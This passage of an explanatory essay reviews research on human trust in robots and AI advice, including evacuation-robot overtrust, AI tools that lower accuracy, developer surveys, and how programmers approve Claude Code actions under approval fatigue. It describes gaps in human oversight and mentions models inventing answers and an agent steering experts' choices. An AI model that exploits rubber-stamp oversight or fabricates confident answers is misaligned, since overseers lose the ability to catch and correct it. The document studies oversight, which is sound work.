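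The scores were part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's uncertainty scores without selecting for quality, and such models are often confident when they are wrong. The scores may therefore have been little better than the random marks on the routes. The model was also a small one from 2024, so newer models may give more useful warnings.

Better scores would not be enough on their own. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. If a model is right on about 70% of the answers it scores at 70%, a user can expect about three errors in ten but cannot tell which answers are wrong. The scores improve her decisions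 only if she can find a better answer elsewhere when the score is low. Even careful checking did not guarantee this in the medical study, where one participant searched the web, felt very confident and still got half of the questions wrong.

### Repair or persuasion

A message that raises trust in a system looks like persuasion if the system performs no better than before. The warehouse robot promised to bring the right box next time, then brought the wrong one just as often. Anyone whose trust had fully returned after each promise would have been mistaken, so it is good that none of the messages restored trust. Broken promises may also backfire. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used simpler messages.

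The reply is that people can lose more trust than an error justifies, and then a message that raises trust makes them more accurate. The running count shows when this is so. Suppose two participants start with the equivalent of 9 successes and 1 failure, so that both have trust of 0.90. They see the robot bring seven right boxes and three wrong ones. The first gives every box the same weight, and the second counts each failure three times. Their trust becomes

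$$\text{first: } \frac{9+7}{20} = 0.80, \qquad \text{second: } \frac{9+7}{26} \approx 0.62.$$

The robot is right 70% of the time. An apology that raised trust by 0.08 would bring the second participant's trust almost exactly to that level, but it would raise the first participant's from 0.80 to 0.88, further above the robot's actual accuracy. The robot gives both the same apology because it has no information about how much either trusts it. Whether a message repairs trust or inflates it therefore depends on the listener, and an experiment that reports only average trust can't show which happened.

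Attempts to repair trust are easier to justify when the system has changed. Esterwood told the University of Michigan School of Information that a robot that has learned from a mistake may never get the chance to show it, because people have stopped relying on it, as the plant operators did when they switched a pump to manual. If engineers have corrected the map, telling the driver so gives her information she couldn't get from her own count of good and bad routes. Esterwood concludes that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back people's trust.

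Researchers could test whether a message informs people or merely persuades them by giving everyone the same message after a failure but fixing the fault for only half of them. Both groups would then need enough further trials to find out whether their robot had been repaired. If the message informs people, those with the repaired robot should return to it sooner than they would have without the message, and those with the faulty robot should soon stop believing the message. The warehouse experiment could not test this because the robot made an error at every third box, whatever it had said.

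## Robots and AI advice that people follow despite errors

People sometimes keep relying on a machine after it fails, although attempts to repair trust are based on the assumption that they stop. In one experiment, people followed a robot during a fire alarm minutes after it had led them to the wrong room.

### A guide robot in a smoky building

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would trust a robot that had just made a mistake. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The volunteers did not know what the study was about or that a hidden researcher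 was steering the robot.

The main experiment had 26 participants. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While each participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

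The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up studies with worse failures. In some cases the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, the robot pointed during the alarm to a dark room that had no visible exit and furniture in the way. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail followed it or stood by it. Since all 13 in the main experiment followed it, 14 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have done one or the other. People who stood by the robot in the smoke did not obey it, but they did not leave the building either. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to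 stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

The dark room is better evidence of overtrust than the main experiment. There, smoke filled the hallway people had entered through, so they had some reason to prefer another way out whatever they thought of the robot. The samples are also small, so even if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that got lost, the true share who would do so could be as low as about 75%.

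### The same emergency on a screen

Even 75% would be far more than the same group had found a year earlier in a virtual office. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a simulated robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another about as far away. Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed its guidance, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had made the detour.

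People may have forgiven the physical robot and not the virtual one because they were trying to do different things. People in the virtual version were told that they would not survive unless they got out quickly, whereas volunteers in the real building may have been following the robot to be polite or to complete the study, as the researchers suggested. Time pressure doesn't easily explain the difference, because only the virtual emergency is known to have displayed a countdown. The belief that a laboratory is safe doesn't explain it alone either. Some people in the real building said that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and several put it down to the experiment, but people at a computer were in no danger at all.

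The explanation that people followed the robot because they saw no alternative fits the evidence better. In the virtual version, people were told that they could take any path. In the real building, many people did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues add that people in emergencies tend to become passive and accept instructions. They conclude that the volunteers may not have been trusting the robot at all, since their definition of trust requires a person to see that she has a choice.

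The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over a video link. They also describe a study outside the laboratory in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked student residence. These people didn't know they were in an experiment, so awareness of being in one can't explain why thirteen of the fifteen who thought the robot might be a bomb threat let it in anyway.

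In the virtual office, when a robot that had made a detour promised during the alarm to be a better guide "this time", people followed it about as often as they followed a robot that had made no detour. A similar promise just after the detour had no significant effect. The message "This exit is closer" also worked, although the two exits were about equally far away and nobody tried to check. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about the present emergency seems more definite than one about a next time that might not happen. They excluded people who could not recall the message, so the messages may work less well on people who pay less attention.

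### Distrusting a robot and doing what it asks

In the virtual office, people showed less trust both in what they said and in how they behaved, but in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), only stated trust fell. Forty people went one at a time to a house in Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, but a robot was there. It worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out their choices wrongly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

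The robot then made four odd requests. It asked each visitor to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it supplied. People rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked.

A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), examines the visitors' reasons. Of the 40 people, 26 gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning they had simply followed instructions. Eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally behave this way, and six expressed regret. But people's willingness to obey depended on the task, including whether its effects could be undone.

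The visitors may have thought the robot's faults were irrelevant to its requests, since a robot that steers badly could still have the right instructions about the post. They also had little to lose, because the letters, the plant and the laptop all belonged to someone else. The study had only 40 people in two groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference in compliance.

Whether people act on their distrust may depend partly on the stakes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people went through two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot. In one version, a quick exit earned a bonus of up to $1 per maze. In the other, the maze was a building in an emergency, and people "survived" only if they got out within a minute. The robot led some people straight to the exit, but with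 others it took a long route or stopped in the wrong place.

| People who used the robot in the first maze | Bonus: robot succeeded | Bonus: robot failed | Emergency: robot succeeded | Emergency: robot failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used it again | 83% | 70% | 97% | 52% |
| Said they trusted it the second time | 80% | 40% | 90% | 35% |

Failure reduced stated trust by similar amounts in both versions, but it changed behaviour much more in the emergency one. When only a bonus was at stake, 42 of the 60 people who had seen the robot fail used it again, and 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Fifteen of the 42 gave curiosity as their reason, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. The emergency robot also had arms and signs that the other robot lacked, so the stakes may not be the only cause of the difference.

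The idea that a poor guide beats none shows how trust can fall without changing what a person does. Suppose a driver in a strange town thinks that her own guesses would be right half of the time. She will follow her navigation app as long as she trusts it more than that. In the running count, where each failure counts three times for her, one bad route lowered her trust from 0.90 to 0.69. Two more in a row would take it to

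$$\frac{9}{16} \approx 0.56, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \frac{9}{19} \approx 0.47.$$

Only the third failure changes her behaviour, although a questionnaire would have recorded the largest fall after the first.

People's trust ratings can also match their actions without trust having caused those actions. After the physical evacuation, 81% of people said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred how much they trusted the robot from what they had just done. If so, a questionnaire given afterward adds little to what the researchers had already observed.

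### Failures that nobody recognises

The researchers meant people to notice all of these robots' failures, but this took some effort to achieve. While designing the mazes, Robinette and colleagues tried and rejected several other failures. One robot nearly reached the exit and then kept driving into a wall, but people did not understand that it was stuck. Another searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

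Bad advice can be even harder to recognise. Ahmed and colleagues found that people playing the Bristol balloon game changed how much risk they took once the robot joined them, even though its advice was random. They had little opportunity to discover that the advice was worthless because the game was one of chance. Practice may explain part of the change, since the robot joined only for the second half.

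### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on what happens when an AI is nearly always wrong and its users can't easily tell. In one experiment (Study 1b), access to AI advice cut people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. In three others combined, it cut their accuracy from 27% to 9%. In Study 2 alone, their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported these figures together in July 2026, though they come from different comparisons.

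Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. In Study 1a, people could ask the model the questions live. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, they could ask to see one of its earlier wrong answers, and in Study 4 such an answer appeared automatically. Some participants in Studies 2, 3 and 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

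| Study | Money at stake | Declined to answer: no AI → AI | Right answers: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People followed the advice even on some questions they could have answered correctly themselves. In Study 3, with no money at stake, people without AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, they got 87% wrong. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points came from questions they would otherwise have declined and 17 from questions they would otherwise have got right.

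People also became much too confident with AI. In Study 2, people who had no AI and no money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time. With AI, average confidence was 76 and people were right 10% of the time. Confidence ratings are not exactly probabilities, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Money made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3), and in Study 4 their accuracy doubled, though only from 7% to 14%. Under the payment rule, someone who thinks she is right with probability $p$ can expect to gain

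$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \text{ cents}$$

by answering, so she should answer only if $p$ is above one half. People with AI advice felt more confident than that, so answering made sense to them. It cost them money all the same. From the averages in Study 2, people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without it.

Whether participants were sensible to delegate depends on what they could have known about the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants weren't told that the questions were chosen to make the model fail. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly, so people used to such models had reason to expect good answers. When no money was at stake, a wrong guess also carried no penalty. The experiments show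 that people couldn't detect this model's errors and rarely allowed for the possibility of them. They don't show how people treat AI advice that is usually right. They also didn't measure trust, so participants may have followed the advice simply because it made it easier to write something down.

### Why trust follows visible errors

An error that nobody notices can't reduce trust, and the running count would record it as a success. Let $e$ be the share of a system's answers that are wrong, and $s$ the share of those errors that its user notices. If she checks nothing further, the system will seem to be right

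$$1 - e \times s$$

of the time. Suppose one assistant is wrong on 10 of 100 questions and its user notices 9 of the errors, perhaps because they are absurd. It seems to be right 91% of the time. A second assistant is wrong on 20 questions, but its errors are plausible and she notices only 2. It seems to be right 98% of the time, so she prefers the worse assistant.

Giving failures extra weight makes this worse. If she starts with no record and counts each noticed failure three times, her trust becomes

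$$\text{first assistant: } \frac{91}{91+27} \approx 0.77, \qquad \text{second assistant: } \frac{98}{98+6} \approx 0.94.$$

One AI assistant is right 90% of the time and another 80%. A user now trusts the better one too little and the worse one too much, although she treats every error she sees the same way.

Algorithm aversion and the film results are compatible because the experiments gave people different feedback. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people saw the true result after each forecast, so they could see every error. The film experiments did not give people the right answers as they went along. AI now makes good advice easy to get, but research described in University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) found that people make less use of high-quality advice than they could.

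The physical evacuation is harder to reconcile with algorithm aversion, because most of the people whose robot got lost said that they had noticed. But nobody in the smoky hallway was given an explicit choice. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people outright whether to rely on the model or on a human, and participants in the virtual office were told that they could take any path. In both of those studies, many people abandoned a machine that they had seen fail. If a notice in the hallway had reminded people that they could use any exit, and most had then left by the marked door, the original result would look like a failure to consider the alternatives. If they had still followed the robot, the result would be much stronger evidence that, in an emergency, people's trust can survive an error they have seen.

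## Programmers who supervise AI coding tools, and what human oversight requires

Programmers who use AI coding tools check the tools' output many times a day as part of their job, whereas the volunteers in the smoky hallway had to judge a robot once, in a hurry. This makes programmers a useful field case for *human oversight*, the task of watching an AI system, noticing its failures and correcting or stopping it.

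### What developers say about the tools

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large annual survey. From 2023 to 2025, more and more respondents used AI tools, but their opinion of the tools got worse.

| Share of respondents who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | – |
| View the tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
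| Trust the tools' accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | new question |
| Distrust the tools' accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | new question |

The usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the earlier opinions come from Tech.co's *Survey* and Tech Brew (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also cites a lower figure for trust in 2025, 29%, down from 40% in earlier years.

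The most common complaint in Stack Overflow's (2025) survey, from 66% of respondents, was about AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite". Forty-five percent complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time, and only 4% reported no problems. Experienced developers were the most suspicious, with 21% highly distrusting the tools' accuracy. An almost-right program is harder to supervise than a broken one, because it may run normally until someone enters an unusual date or uploads an empty file.

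The survey asked about trust differently in 2026. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and only 7% trust it for important decisions too, while 12% don't trust it for most tasks. Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and compares the total, 87%, with 31% the year before. The higher total is not evidence of a recovery, because a programmer who "somewhat distrusted" the tools in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that she trusts them when she can check the result.

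### How use can rise while trust falls

A programmer doesn't need to trust a tool much to find it worth using, provided that she can check its work cheaply. Suppose that writing a piece of code herself takes 60 minutes, and that getting it from an AI tool and testing it takes 20. If the code is wrong, she throws it away and writes her own. When the tool is right with probability $p$, the job takes her an average of

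$$20 + 60(1-p) \text{ minutes},$$

which is less than 60 whenever $p$ is above one third. Her trust could fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and she would still save time, though only 4 minutes instead of 22. The calculation assumes that her tests catch every error, and almost-right code is the kind most likely to get past them.

Distrust may therefore affect how people use the tools more than whether they use them. In the 2025 survey, 76% did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, where a mistake can reach customers immediately. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

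Programmers have been similarly cautious with *agents*, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April 2026, in which 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. But 63% rarely or never let them run without supervision. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%.

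People may also keep using an unreliable tool because of what it lets them do. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. A business owner told them that her chatbot had said it would prepare an investor presentation and then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had made her more capable overall. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said their trust couldn't be broken because they had never had any.

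The study recruited only people who used chatbots every day, so it excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad error. It shows that some people keep using chatbots despite serious failures, but it does not show how many.

### Why the surveys can't show that errors caused the distrust

Programmers may have lost trust in the tools because they used them more and saw more errors. The surveys fit this explanation but can't establish it, because they didn't follow the same people from year to year or record the errors those people saw. Some respondents had little experience to judge by. In 2025, about 26,400 people said that they used AI tools, but 33,244 answered the question about accuracy, so at least 6,800 of the answers came from people who did not currently use them.

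The mix of respondents may also have changed. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), people choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. AI now answers many questions that once sent programmers to the site. Those who are happy with AI's answers have less reason to visit, so the remaining respondents could be more sceptical of AI.

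Changes in the answer options also make the two years harder to compare. Stack Overflow says that a neutral option introduced in 2025 redistributed some of the answers about accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain the whole change. Trust and distrust together made up 74% of answers in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so people did not simply switch to neutral answers.

Even if errors caused the fall, the surveys can't show whether programmers' trust became more accurate, because they didn't measure how often the tools were wrong. Programmers may have expected too much at first, or they may have given the tools harder jobs as the tools improved.

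### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Records of programmers' behavior avoid some of these problems. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running each command or changing a file, though users could choose to approve everything automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often; The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the rate rose from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little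 need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That could be a better way to supervise, since it saves attention for the moments that need it. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users are more alert. Suppose people interrupt only in sessions where they approve every step automatically, and all sessions are equally long. New users then interrupt 5 of every 20 automatically approved steps, or 25%, and experienced users interrupt 9 of every 40, or about 22%. On these assumptions, total interruptions rise only because experienced users approve more of the work automatically.

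Experienced users may also differ from people who tried the agent and gave up. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that, because manual approval was the default, part of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste as they got to know the product.

Independent data suggest that users actively supervise these tools. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and sent it a correction after about 46% of their prompts. They corrected it about as often when it wrote all the code. Users can fix a badly written function by having the agent rewrite it, but a correction comes too late if the agent has already deleted a customer database.

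### A dangerous command among harmless ones

People approved 93% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The earlier article describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether a programmer is reviewing requests carefully, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and that two programmers each reject 300, so both approve 97%. One reads carefully and catches 9 of the dangerous requests, while the other rejects requests at random and would catch 0.3 on average.

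Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect on the computer. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

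This is strong evidence that many people approve requests without reading them, although the figure may be too low for programmers at work. The testers were using somebody else's test system and had little to lose, like the visitors who poured orange juice into a stranger's plant. The apparent fall over time is also less certain, because people who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the result to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which most subscribers now have by default.

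Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. But a programmer can see from a plan what the agent is trying to do, and can read a few plans more carefully than hundreds of commands.

Reviewing the larger decisions does not guarantee independent judgment, though. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. For decisions with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly assigned which answer the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that answer 86% of the time. If each decision had two options, analysts the agent did not influence would have matched it about half the time. The analysts were not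 necessarily wrong to agree, since the options were reasonable, but the agent was shaping decisions that people usually assume the expert makes.

### Reliable machines and unpractised supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

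When an automated plant runs well, its operators get worse at both monitoring it and taking over from it. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand become slower and clumsier at it and lose their sense of what the plant is doing, yet taking over in an emergency requires more skill than normal running. They also can't watch closely for hours while almost nothing happens. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of automated plants still had skills from years of manual work, which their successors might never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

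A second irony is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right.

Bainbridge's paper argues from industrial experience rather than an experiment, but programmers report some of what she would predict. In the 2025 survey, 20% said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving, and 16% said they found it hard to understand how or why AI-generated code worked. The survey recorded only their impressions. Programmers can also keep in practice by writing some code themselves, which is easier to arrange than having operators run a chemical plant by hand.

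Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) explains why even skilled people miss a machine's failures. It uses *complacency* to mean checking an automated system too little and so missing failures that a person doing the task by hand would have noticed. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. In earlier experiments by Parasuraman and others, people who monitored an automated aid whose reliability stayed constant while they did two other tasks missed many of its failures. They did much better when the aid's reliability kept changing or when monitoring was their only task.

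On this view, complacency depends on where people direct their attention, and trust is only one influence on that. Complacency also reinforces itself, because each time someone skips a check and notices no harm, skipping seems safe, even if they missed an error. Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias as closely related, since people who follow a wrong recommendation have often not looked at the evidence against it, or have looked without taking it in. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove them.

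Checking a reliable system less often can be reasonable. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than they ought to, given how rarely the system fails and what else they have to do. Even a supervisor who divides her time ideally will miss some failures. A programmer may be using her time sensibly when she skims harmless file changes, as long as she reads every command that deletes data.

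### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, assess credit or operate medical devices. Ordinary coding tools are not usually in this category. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

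- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

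These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Of Article 14's requirements, awareness of automation bias fits the evidence least well. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent the bias, so a supervisor may know about it and still approve a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones. The other requirements matter more, but a stop button helps only if someone notices a reason to press it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also mentions only excessive reliance, although overseers can do harm by rejecting good output too.

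### More suspicion or better judgement

Making overseers more suspicious leads them to accept fewer wrong results but reject more right ones. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. A suspicious overseer rejects 90% of the wrong results and 30% of the right ones. A trusting overseer rejects 30% of the wrong results and 1% of the right ones.

| Out of 1,000 results | Suspicious overseer | Trusting overseer |
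|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 5 | 35 |
| Good results rejected | 285 | about 10 |

The two overseers are equally good at telling correct results from incorrect ones. On *d′*, the measure Carter and colleagues used for their ship-spotting aid, both score about 1.8. They differ only in how much doubt they need before rejecting a result. A hospital might prefer the first overseer if each error could kill a patient. But she rejects 30% of the correct results, and her colleagues may soon stop using the system or ignore its warnings, as some air traffic controllers and nurses did with unreliable alarms.

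Persuading an overseer to trust a tool more or less changes how much of its work she accepts, both good and bad. To let through fewer errors without rejecting more good work, she has to get better at telling the two apart.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Telling people how each case turned out is a promising way to improve their judgement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. They measured *synergy*, which is positive if the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone, and negative if they did worse.

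| What participants received | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback on outcomes | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations from the AI without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(The first two rows cover all the studies, and the last two cover only those in which the AI explained its output.)

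The clearest result is that when people saw explanations but never learned who was right, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people got feedback, explanations were associated with better results, perhaps because people could learn which explanations to believe. The evidence for feedback is limited, since only ten of the 74 studies gave any and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

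Feedback is also much easier to get in some jobs than in others. A programmer can run the code and, if it fails, often finds out within seconds. A recruiter who accepts an AI system's advice to reject an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job.

When real outcomes are slow or hidden, an organisation can give an overseer feedback by occasionally planting an error, recording whether she catches it and then telling her. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for people who approve an AI agent's proposals, with a safeguard that blocks the test action before it can do harm. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

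In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who saw a diagnostic aid fail during training later checked it more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. But too many planted errors would waste time and teach people to reject good work, and overseers who learn to recognise planted errors may catch those and miss real ones. A handful of tests also can't measure one person's detection rate precisely. If she catches 5 out of 10 errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so an organisation would need to run many tests or combine results across a team.

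The evidence that statements of uncertainty help is weaker. The review whose studies Berger and colleagues re-analysed found that displaying an AI system's confidence did not, on average, make a person and the system together perform better than the better of the two alone. Carter and colleagues' informative voice helped a great deal, but its signals were always right. Uncertainty scores therefore need testing before anyone relies on them, ideally to see whether they help people catch more errors.

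Organisations can apply the same test to oversight itself and measure how many errors people catch instead of how much they trust the system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. These records can reveal a person who approves everything within a second, but they are ambiguous, like the 97% approval rate. An expert may approve a routine request quickly, and a slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was away from their desk. Organisations need to count false rejections as well as missed errors, or they will reward overseers for rejecting everything.

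If people catch few errors even after such changes, the safeguard isn't working. The same paper points out that when people approve an agent's actions only as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the organisation's policy states.

### When AI catches the person's mistake

AI systems can also oversee people. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* tested how this affects the trust of the person they both serve. In a simulation, 157 people played students choosing courses with the help of a human adviser. In half of the versions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser did not notice at first. An AI assistant then caught the problem, either when the adviser asked it to check or through automatic monitoring. In a version without AI, the adviser found the mistake by checking a rule book. Every student ended up with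 a valid schedule.

Participants who had seen the adviser make a mistake still rated the adviser as less expert, less honest and less well-meaning, and were less willing to return. The AI gained no detectable trust from catching the mistake. Whether the adviser had called on the AI or it had stepped in by itself also made no significant difference. On average, trust in the adviser fell least with automatic monitoring and most without AI, but those differences could be due to chance.

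So participants did not transfer their trust from the adviser to the AI that corrected her. They may have already expected an AI to catch such errors, in which case its success would have given them no new reason to trust it. The AI was also right every time, so the experiment can't show what would happen if it raised a false alarm or missed a mistake. The researchers inferred from the trust ratings that participants held the adviser responsible, but did not ask them directly about blame.

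The result gives professionals a reason to be wary of checks that their clients can see. An adviser whose AI assistant corrects her in front of clients may lose them to an adviser who makes the same mistakes without being corrected.
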